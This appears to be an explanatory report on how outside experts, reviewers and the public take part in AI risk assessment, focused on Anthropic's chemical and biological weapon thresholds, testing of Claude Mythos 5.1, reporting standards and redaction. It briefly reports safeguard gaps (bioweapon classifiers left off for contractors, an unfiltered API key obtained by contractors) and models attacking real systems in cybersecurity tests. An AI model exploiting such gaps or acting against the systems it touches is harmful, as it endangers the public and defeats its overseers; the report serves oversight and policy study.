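# Outside experts and the public in AI risk assessment

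## Who takes part in AI risk assessment, and in what ways

AI risk assessment means judging how likely and how severe the harms from an AI system are, and giving evidence for that judgement. The companies that develop advanced models do most of it, on their own products, and some governments test models too. People outside these organisations also contribute, including biologists, security researchers, academics and ordinary users. Some run tests for a developer, while others comment on draft policies, review confidential evidence, or report flaws that nobody asked them to look for.

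Developers need outside experts most when they assess the risk from biological weapons. AI companies employ far more software engineers than virologists, and the people who know how pathogens escape, or how an attacker might obtain one, mostly work in laboratories, universities and government agencies. Some of the evidence is also an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread, so a company cannot publish everything and wait for corrections.

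### How a developer assesses a new model

Risk managers in older industries work through planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey around these stages. AI developers do much the same under other names. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary policy called the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Eleven other companies have similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre for AI policy.

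Risk assessment starts with a threat model, which describes one way harm could come about: who would act, what they would need, and where an AI system would help them. Anthropic's policy has four threat models. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that sabotage the organisations using them, and one concerns AI that automates research. Outsiders can contribute at this stage by identifying a route to harm that the company has missed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, which leaves room for such contributions.

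Next the company tests the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released that September, gives a fairly detailed account of this testing. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, but outsiders designed some and took part in others. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help. They then scored its uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. A score of 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond a textbook or a web search, and 4 meant it offered insight that few experts anywhere could. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemistry experts rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

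A consultancy, Frontier Design Group, ran a different exercise, which paired five PhD biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. Two teams included plant pathologists, while the other three had only general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. In one of the automated tests, a set of virology questions with images that the nonprofit SecureBio helped write, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221.

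The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will treat a model as more dangerous. Anthropic has two for these weapons:

- CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.
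- CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the scarce expertise that now holds such weapons back, so that a well-funded team could do with the model what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, while acknowledging that it was hard to be sure. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The CB-2 verdict is a judgement call because the evidence is mixed. Generalists nearly matched specialists in the crop exercise, which suggests that the model can substitute for experts, but the red-teamers' complaints suggest otherwise. Outsiders can dispute how a company weighs such findings. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence, observed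 that most of the CB-2 verdict rested on the model's failures in these human-run exercises.

Outsiders can also dispute the threshold itself. Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern." In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had described the threat as weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The current policy covers weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Such a change can affect the result of every later assessment. To make it, Anthropic needs only its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose part of its board. The policy does not provide for public comment on drafts.

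A company may still release a model that has crossed a threshold if it believes its safeguards will work. For CB-1 models, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. It also vets users who want exemptions, protects the model against theft, and runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. Testing the model cannot show whether the company has turned these protections on everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported one such failure, which Anthropic had disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the model's answers, and about 50,000 people had access.

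Outsiders have the least say in the next step, the decision to release. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying it out, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They tell the board and the trust afterwards. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic says outside testers' findings inform its launch decisions, but it doesn't give the testers a vote.

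The company publishes its assessment last, in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies each new model and reports its tests and safeguards. In a risk report, published every three to six months, the company argues how much risk its models pose overall, given their abilities and its safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The report also covers some models that only employees use. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, "but with substantial uncertainty." Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than sixty pages on misaligned models alone. Readers' ability to check these documents depends on reporting standards that the field has not yet settled.

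The public versions also contain redactions, passages that the company has removed because they are dangerous or confidential. An outside organisation can read most of these passages when it conducts an external review, a written judgement of the developer's assessment. Anthropic must arrange a review only if the redactions stop public readers from judging its conclusions and the report also covers a "highly capable" model, a condition that GovAI calls a very high bar. The trust can ask for a review at any time.

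### Experts and stakeholders

Newcomers tend to confuse biosafety and biosecurity specialists, who often work in the same building. Biosafety specialists work to prevent accidental infection or release. They know about containment, including how air should flow through a laboratory, how protective equipment fails, and what mistakes people make when tired or hurried. Biosecurity specialists work to prevent the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents and knowledge. They consider who might want a pathogen, how those people could order its DNA without a supplier noticing, and which safeguard would stop them.

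Biosecurity and biosafety specialists will interpret the same test result differently. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 noted that its plans sometimes contained tenfold scaling errors. A biosecurity specialist would ask whether such an error would stop an attacker or whether the attacker would notice it. A biosafety specialist would worry that an honest researcher following the plan might handle ten times the intended quantity of a pathogen. Anthropic's list of fields for its expert panel includes biosecurity but not biosafety.

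Stakeholders are another group, made up of the people who face the risk or bear the burden of precautions against it, whether or not they know any virology. In a pandemic nearly everyone faces the risk, but the sequence above gives the general public no part beyond reading the results. The burden of precautions falls on fewer people and is easier to see. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). That average doesn't show how much the rate varies between users, and a biologist's sessions are much more likely to trigger a biology filter than an accountant's. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% by August, though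 virology and toxicology remained off limits. Biomedical organisations that want the less restricted version have to apply for it (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A virologist whose work is blocked by an AI model's filters is both an expert and a stakeholder. The virologist knows which restrictions are pointless but also has a personal reason to want them removed, so developers should seek the virologist's advice and ask about that interest.

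### Degrees of participation

The best-known scale of participation is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks forms of participation by how much power residents gain. Arnstein had worked on citizen participation for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, and was writing about federal programmes that were rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. On the bottom two of the ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people. Arnstein grouped the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because residents can hear and speak but cannot make anyone act. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

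Five degrees are enough for AI risk assessment.

| Degree | What the outsider can do | Example | Nearest rung on Arnstein's ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Read what the company publishes | Readers of a system card | Informing |
| Commenting | Send views that the company may ignore | Public comment on a draft policy | Consultation |
| Advising | Give expert views at the company's request | Biologists who score a model's uplift | Placation, if the advice changes nothing |
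| Reviewing | See the evidence and publish a judgement | External review of a risk report | Between placation and partnership |
| Deciding | Approve or block | A regulator with power over releases | Delegated power |

Most outside work on AI models falls in the first three rows, but some is moving into the fourth. Anthropic has brought in METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), SecureBio, and the consultancy Accenture, all with "employee-like access," according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

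Arnstein's ladder measures power, so it fits technical questions imperfectly. Arnstein also conceded that it simplifies by treating citizens as one bloc and officials as another. A toxicologist who points out a wrong dose figure has no power in Arnstein's sense but may still change the assessment, because the company can check the figure. Power matters more in disputes that measurement can't settle, such as how much pandemic risk is acceptable in return for faster drug discovery.

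### The case for wider participation, and the case against

The standard argument for including the people affected comes from *Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science. The committee objected to the usual practice, in which scientists finish an analysis and officials then explain it to the public. It wanted agencies to combine analysis with deliberation from the start. The committee used "analysis" to mean systematic methods that specialists can check, and "deliberation" to mean discussion in which participants raise questions, weigh reasons and try to persuade each other.

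The committee reasons, roughly, that even a flawless analysis will not help the affected people decide if it was set up to study a different harm from the one that worries them. Every assessment also involves choices that science cannot make, such as which harms to count and how to act under uncertainty. People close to a hazard may know things that the analysts do not, and people who had no part in framing the question have little reason to trust the answer. So deliberation should shape the analysis, the results should go back into the discussion, and the cycle should repeat as often as the decision warrants.

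AI risk reports contain many judgments about how much risk is acceptable. In February, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test." Virologists can say whether a model's answers about viruses are right, but neither they nor Anthropic has special authority on whether society should accept the remaining risk.

Critics reply that participation is slow and can drown out the most knowledgeable people. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm had pushed US regulators to spend heavily on tiny risks, and proposed that a small, insulated group of expert officials set priorities. Slowness is the harder problem for AI. Anthropic released the successor to Claude Fable 5 after twelve weeks and the next version ten weeks later, intervals too short for months of hearings before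 each release.

Delay is a strong argument against consulting the public on every model, but a much weaker one against consulting them on thresholds and acceptable risk, which a company can settle between releases. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, but its policy page, updated December 2, still listed the July version as the latest (Anthropic, 2026). On the concern that participation dilutes expertise, a later National Research Council panel reviewed the research in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) and found that participation tends to improve decisions when agencies run it well, but has sometimes made matters worse. The *Understanding Risk* committee had already advised agencies to fit the amount of deliberation to the decision.

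### Accountability, and five steps from criticism to change

Taking part in an assessment does not necessarily give people the power to hold the assessor to account. Many researchers now use the definition of accountability that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, a professional body or a newspaper's readers, and the consequences can be as informal as bad publicity.

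By this definition, a system card alone does not make a company accountable, because its readers cannot require the company to answer them. An external reviewer with the right to ask questions and publish a judgement comes closer, but usually cannot impose any consequence beyond embarrassment.

Outside criticism has to go through several steps before it changes what a company or government does, and it can stall at any of them. The first is disclosure, when the assessor lets someone outside see its claims and evidence. The second is criticism, when that person identifies an error, a gap or a weak inference. The third is the reply, when the assessor responds with reasons, whether or not it agrees. The fourth is correction, when the assessor changes the assessment. METR (2026) got about this far with the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It published a review,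 then updated it to take account of revisions it expected Anthropic to make.

The fifth step is consequence, a change in conduct such as a later release, a tighter safeguard or a penalty. According to Johnson, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would hold back a new model for six weeks because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. The delay was a costly consequence, but Amodei credited the company's own staff, not outsiders, with finding the problem.

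## What a published assessment must show before outsiders can check it

Outsiders can't check a company's assessment if it publishes only its conclusion. They also need to know what the company tested, which version of the model it used, who scored the results, and how the scores led to the conclusion. Companies could publish most of these details without any danger. In biology, a few of them could help an attacker, which gives developers a real reason to withhold some details but also an excuse to withhold more than they need to.

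### What a critic needs to know

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is an unusually detailed checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Most of the paper's eight authors work at GovAI, METR or SecureBio. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups. Some criteria are alternatives, because a test graded by people calls for different details from one graded by software. Version 1 applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set way of scoring them. It covers only the reporting of a test, so a company can get full marks for fully describing a bad one.

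A critic has to know which harm a test bears on, which is not always obvious. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 received RNA sequences with numerical scores for some unknown property, predicted the scores of other sequences, and designed new ones to score as high as possible. The task had no explicit connection to weapons, but Anthropic explained that sequence design is a common early step in many routes to harm, such as enhancing a pathogen or making a new toxin. It treats a good result as a necessary but insufficient sign that a model can design new biological sequences. A virologist can dispute that reasoning, for instance by pointing to a much harder later step.

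A sample question also helps outsiders check an assessment. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) could not tell whether those questions required recalling facts or planning, or how detailed an answer had to be. A single example, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would have made both clear.

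Companies test several versions of a model, and the choice of version affects the score. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, gives a better measure of a model's abilities than a version that keeps refusing to answer. STREAM therefore asks for the exact version tested, the safeguards that were running, and the elicitation, which is what the testers did to get the model's best performance, including the tools and computing budget they gave it.

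Small changes to a test can also hide progress or make it appear where there is none. OpenAI gave its o3 model the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that Anthropic also uses, in a version where the model picks one right answer. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. In 2026, Anthropic changed its set-up for this test, which reversed the order of two models. Opus 5 had led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56, and afterwards Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, and readers can judge that for themselves because it published both sets of figures.

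A published assessment must also compare the model's scores with human scores. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the chart showed modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts took the harder version of that test.

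The people who grade answers can be wrong or disagree, so STREAM asks for details of who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. Anthropic reported its three chemists' ratings of Mythos 5.1 separately, which showed a disagreement that an average would have hidden. In the crop-fungus exercise, independent experts graded all the plans, but Anthropic did not say how many experts there were or measure how often they agreed.

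Companies rarely supply the last item, the result that would have changed their conclusion. STREAM asks them to state it and to say whether they wrote it down before testing. Otherwise a company can always find a reason why a high score doesn't count. The change to the CB-2 threshold shows why this matters. As The Next Web pointed out, CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help" people making novel weapons, and now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, shortly after that revision. It placed the model below CB-2 but thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." Mythos 5 may well have met the old wording.

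Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that developers now treat such thresholds as adjustable. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, he would expect the company to rewrite the threshold. He doesn't want thresholds frozen, because a company that could never loosen a rule would avoid making strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them when a release is pending. In Anthropic's defence, it restricted the biology abilities of Mythos 5 and 5.1 more tightly than those of its weaker models, even though it classed both Mythos models below CB-2.

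### How company reports have measured up

Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, used it to score reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them scored most tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object. Judged generously, by the best treatment of each criterion in any of the reports, the companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the tally and fully met eight. No company even partly met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating a concrete result that would overturn the conclusion.

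Individual tests did worse.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so they were not trying to meet it. But Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, and other developers disclosed less.

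Some AI developers publish much less than others about their biological testing. In June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a survey of eight developers, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). It found no published information on biological testing from four of them: xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and a smaller related model.

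Ho and Berg found even Anthropic's descriptions puzzling. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic had set its level for "significant additional risk" at five times the baseline, which would be 125%. That might make sense if scores could go above 100%, but Anthropic's report did not give the range. Ho and Berg also doubted that the tests addressed the sceptics' main points, since written questions can't measure manual skill in a laboratory or the difficulty of getting into a well-equipped one. They concluded that the published tests were not strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. But the tests couldn't rule it out either, so Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in turning on stricter safeguards.

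In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic published the scales its red-teamers used to rate uplift and the feasibility of plans, and described the human baseline for its RNA test in some detail. It also disclosed weaknesses that a critic could use. For example, it plans to drop a test in which models design DNA that evades suppliers' safety checks, because the automatic scoring can pass designs that would never produce a working virus and reject ones that might. Evidence from actual use has also begun to appear. Zimmermann (2026), in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, reported that Anthropic had published suspected cases that September and believed no other company had done so.

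Many of the tests are also now too easy for models. In 2025, models had largely mastered two of the three most common public benchmarks. On the third, the Virology Capabilities Test, they now score more than twice as high as expert virologists. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. Anthropic now calls automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and relies on expert red-teaming for much of its verdict. STREAM's first version does not cover red-teaming, so a company could follow it fully and still describe the most important evidence poorly.

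### Checking the verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 an outside group reviewed the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 using only public evidence. The reviewers agreed that the model probably had not crossed the threshold, but they objected to how Anthropic had reached that view. Most of their objections can be checked against the system card.

The reviewers thought the verdict relied too heavily on a few people, perhaps fewer than ten, with only three judging chemical weapons. The card confirms the figure of three but gives no total for the biologists, only a chart with a dot for each rating. Three people whose ratings of a model range from useless to expert-level can't settle much about it, so the reviewers' advice to recruit more experts is sound.

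Besides the panel, Anthropic had human evidence from the crop exercise, and for the first time it asked its own STEM fellows to try designing a harmful agent. The model contributed a lot to the fellows' designs, but the plans had large gaps and were rated only marginally feasible. The fellows also found that they needed their own expertise to get useful answers from the model.

The reviewers' most technical objection concerned the RNA test. They suspected that Anthropic had given the model too small a budget to show its full ability, and estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times more resources. They based this estimate on a price of $50 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and on the $150 to $250 an hour that they believed Anthropic pays scientists in this field. The card gives the other figures needed to check the estimate, including those for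 a second version of the test.

| | Human participants | Mythos 5.1, main test | Mythos 5.1, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 2 to 3 hours | 2 hours of tool use | 24 hours of tool use |
| Tokens | None | 1 million | 2 million |
| Earlier attempts to learn from | None | None | Eight scored reports by an older Claude model |
| Cost at the reviewers' prices | $300 to $750 | $50 | $100 |

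At those prices, the people in the main test cost 6 to 15 times as much as the model, not 2 to 10 times as the reviewers estimate. The gap would be twofold only if a participant worked two hours at $50 an hour, which is a third of the lowest wage the reviewers mention. Their arithmetic therefore doesn't reproduce their estimate, although both show that people cost more than the model.

The inputs are also uncertain. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, lists a price of $50 per million tokens the model writes and $10 per million it reads. If the token allowance covers both, the real bill was lower and the gap wider. The wage, however, may be too high, which would narrow the gap. The 57 participants were not Anthropic scientists, and many may have earned less. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had been testing people from the top of the US job market since 2018, and Anthropic calls them "candidates"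 at one point, which suggests a hiring exercise. The reviewers also left out the cost of the model's GPU, a chip for heavy computation.

Dollars are a poor way to compare a person with a model, because a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, far more than anyone could write in three hours. The objection is stronger without the comparison, because CB-2 concerns a well-funded team, which would not stop at $50. If the model's score keeps rising as the budget grows, a test with a small budget understates the risk. The reviewers asked for a larger budget, a chart of scores against computing power, or a reason for the limit.

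The second version of the test only partly addresses the reviewers' concerns, and their review does not discuss it. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when it had more time, twice the tokens and the older model's reports to learn from. But Anthropic changed all three conditions at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the extra time and tokens.

It's also doubtful that a higher score would have changed the verdict. On the main test, Mythos 5.1 already did better on average than three-quarters of the human participants at designing sequences and nine-tenths of them at predicting scores, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top of the job market at this kind of task, but still placed it below CB-2 because of the weaknesses its red-teamers had found. A bigger budget might have lifted the model's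 average above the best human's score, the higher of two marks Anthropic set for the test, but Anthropic did not commit to a different verdict if that happened.

The reviewers' remaining complaint was that no third party had assessed the model's chemical and biological abilities or checked Anthropic's claims about CB-2. The complaint holds, because the card does not report any outside organisation's own judgement on whether the model had crossed the threshold. For automated research, it does report that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's. Outsiders did much of the chemical and biological work. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop the long virology tasks, Dyno graded the RNA designs, and Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise. An outside judgement would have been especially useful because the red-teamers had mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version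 of the model. Anthropic suspected that this version showed the disqualifying weaknesses more strongly than the final one, which it said modestly reduced its confidence.

The reviewers could object to the budgets only because Anthropic had published the token allowance and the hours. If it had left them out, as companies often did in 2025, the test would have looked like a fair comparison between people and a machine.

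### The contractor conversations

Readers could not have learned from these tests, however detailed the report, that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months. STREAM covers what a model can do, but once a model reaches CB-1, the public's safety also depends on the classifiers running wherever people use it.

The Next Web reported that about 133 million exchanges passed through those platforms in that time. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the relatively unskilled attackers CB-1 covers. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both logging and blocking, so the system raised no alerts to review.

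Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harmful purposes. This is fairly reassuring, but people read only 92 transcripts, and the rest of the conclusion depends on Claude Sonnet 5 having flagged any misuse that occurred.

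The discovery undermined an assessment that outsiders had already read. Anthropic had published its February risk report while the filters were still off, without considering the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August it raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and warned that other undiscovered gaps of this kind now seemed more likely.

Outsiders used the disclosure within a day. A security blogger, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlighted the "quiet retroactive downgrade" of the February rating. The Next Web called the contractor gap more serious than the change in Anthropic's misalignment rating, which most of the coverage had led with. It also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the report. Mowshowitz thought the trust should ask for one next time.

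He would also now suspect that anyone who claimed to have got past the classifiers had found a route where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a clever prompt that evaded them. Such a route had turned up in April 2026, when an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained an API key with direct access to its models. For about two weeks, that access included the powerful Claude Mythos Preview with no biological filter.

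Mowshowitz nevertheless thought somewhat better of Anthropic afterwards, because he had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected the company to reveal them. That is fair, but his improved opinion depended on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst mistakes, which readers of a redacted report cannot check.

### Information hazards and tiered disclosure

The DNA test shows why developers redact. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens, but did not name the pathogen. A virologist would want the name because success with a harmless relative of a common virus would matter much less than success with a likely pandemic agent, and an attacker would want it for much the same reason. McCaslin and colleagues add that a report can do harm by drawing attention to information, which may be true even if the information is already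 published.

Companies sometimes leave out more than this danger justifies. Ho and Berg noted that the reports they surveyed omitted the possible range of scores, the elicitation methods and the identity of the red-teamers, none of which seems likely to help anyone build a weapon. In general, details about how a company ran a test are much safer to publish than details about what the model got right.

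The usual answer for details too dangerous to publish is tiered disclosure, in which the public reads a version with gaps and a few trusted outsiders see more. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer give the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. Reed and colleagues followed this rule in their scoring. When a company withheld information it considered sensitive, they counted it as reported only if a third party had vouched for it.

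Anthropic uses a version of this system. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to METR and to an internal stress-testing team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. It did much the same with a later report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In that report, Anthropic said it redacted passages that would directly help people misuse AI, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Most readers would accept redactions that prevent misuse, but they have more reason to question those that protect the company from competitors.

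The weakness of tiered disclosure is that readers can't assess the withheld material or judge whether it needed to be withheld. A case from the August report suggests that a company can redact too much. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5, with access to internal messages, documents and code, check the report's section on misaligned models. The resulting review, which Anthropic published, criticized the company for redacting an entire incident when it could have given a less specific account. According to the review, the incident was among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Without the review, outside readers could not have known that the incident was important.

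US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company told him the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents. Casar (2026) replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim while Anthropic withheld the logs.

A trusted reader can vouch for the unpublished parts of an assessment, but the public has to know how free that reader was to object. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. They also said they made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, without altering any of their conclusions.

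## Biosafety and biosecurity specialists as contributors

Specialists in biology mostly contribute to an assessment while the company or its contractors are still gathering evidence, before METR and other outside reviewers judge what the company has written. They describe routes to harm, write test questions, probe models, grade answers, run laboratory trials, make forecasts and read drafts.

A few organisations arrange much of this work. SecureBio helped develop several of Anthropic's tests. It also finds experts whose scores can be compared with the models', checks the quality of tests and assesses whole models before release, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). In 2025 it gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of training data, so its specialists now also influence what some models learn.

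### Describing routes to harm

A specialist who works on a threat model receives a description of what the AI can do, and perhaps some case histories, then describes the steps an attacker would take and how hard each one is. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines such judgements in a model with six parameters, drawing on interviews with biology and biosecurity experts, a study of past attacks and a forecasting survey. The parameters include the number of people with the resources and intent to attack, their chances of technical and operational success, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of people it might kill.

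Few specialists know every stage of the route to biological harm. A virologist can estimate how often a beginner would fail to grow a virus, but may know no more than a layperson about how many people would want to try. Estimating each stage separately lets experts address the part they know, and lets critics dispute one number without rejecting the rest. It doesn't make the total reliable, because when the stages are multiplied, an estimate that is ten times too high makes the final figure ten times too high.

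Specialists also tend to describe the dangers they have worked on, and that experience is useful for setting priorities. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* draws on decades of debate about risky research and proposes giving priority to tests for abilities that could lead to transmissible outbreaks, and running them before release. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) report in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* that biosecurity experts and AI developers at a workshop in Paris preferred specific, measurable warning signs to broad scenarios. But a company that tests only for the signs its advisers thought of will probably miss a route to harm that none of them had considered.

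### Writing test questions

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-documented case of specialists writing questions for AI models. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organization wanted to measure the kind of troubleshooting help that a researcher usually gets from a colleague. It recruited virologists by email and at a conference, and required at least a year of graduate-level research experience, though contributors averaged nearly six. The 68 contributors wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

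To get a human score, SecureBio gave each virologist questions on the methods they said they knew best, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025 and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached 58% on Anthropic's version of the test.

Surprisingly, virologists got less than a quarter of the marks in their own specialities. SecureBio suggests this is because each answer records a consensus among several virologists, which one working alone often fails to reach. In a real laboratory, that person would show the picture to colleagues. Models are trained on papers, online forums and patents from across the field, so they may be better at predicting what those colleagues would say. But when Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) compared o3 with teams of virologists in *Forecasting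 LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, they found that o3 already matched the best team.

SecureBio's choice of questions affects what the scores mean. Its web-search filter removed easy questions, so the average understates how much virologists know about routine work. SecureBio also left out some material it considered too hazardous, so the scores don't cover the most dangerous methods. The remaining techniques are standard ones that researchers use every day for good purposes. In a few cases models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, so the experts may have been wrong. Errors in the answer key may therefore explain part of the gap between 58% and a perfect score, and this will get harder to check as models improve.

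### Probing models and grading answers

Specialists who probe a model usually get a scenario, a limited number of hours and a version of the model without its normal safeguards. They return ratings and comments. Their expertise can distort the result in either direction. An expert who already knows the answer may give the model little credit for supplying it. But experts also ask better questions than beginners and notice wrong answers, so they may get much more out of the model than the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 covers.

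The developer's staff know how to get the best performance from the model in the exercise, but if they also choose the testers and the scenario, they can influence the outcome without meaning to. In its *NIST AISI RFI* (2024), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a group of researchers and companies, told the US government's AI Safety Institute that organisers should think carefully about what role, if any, to give the developer. It also advised organisers not to circulate results widely until the developer, and the developers of other models likely to have the same problem, had had time to fix it.

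Graders score answers against a marking scheme. A grader who knows that an answer came from an AI may mark it more harshly or be too impressed by its fluency, so careful organisers hide the source. This doesn't help when an answer goes beyond what the grader knows, or when a plan reads well but would fail in the laboratory. A laboratory trial avoids some of these problems because an instrument can count the living cells in a dish.

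### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

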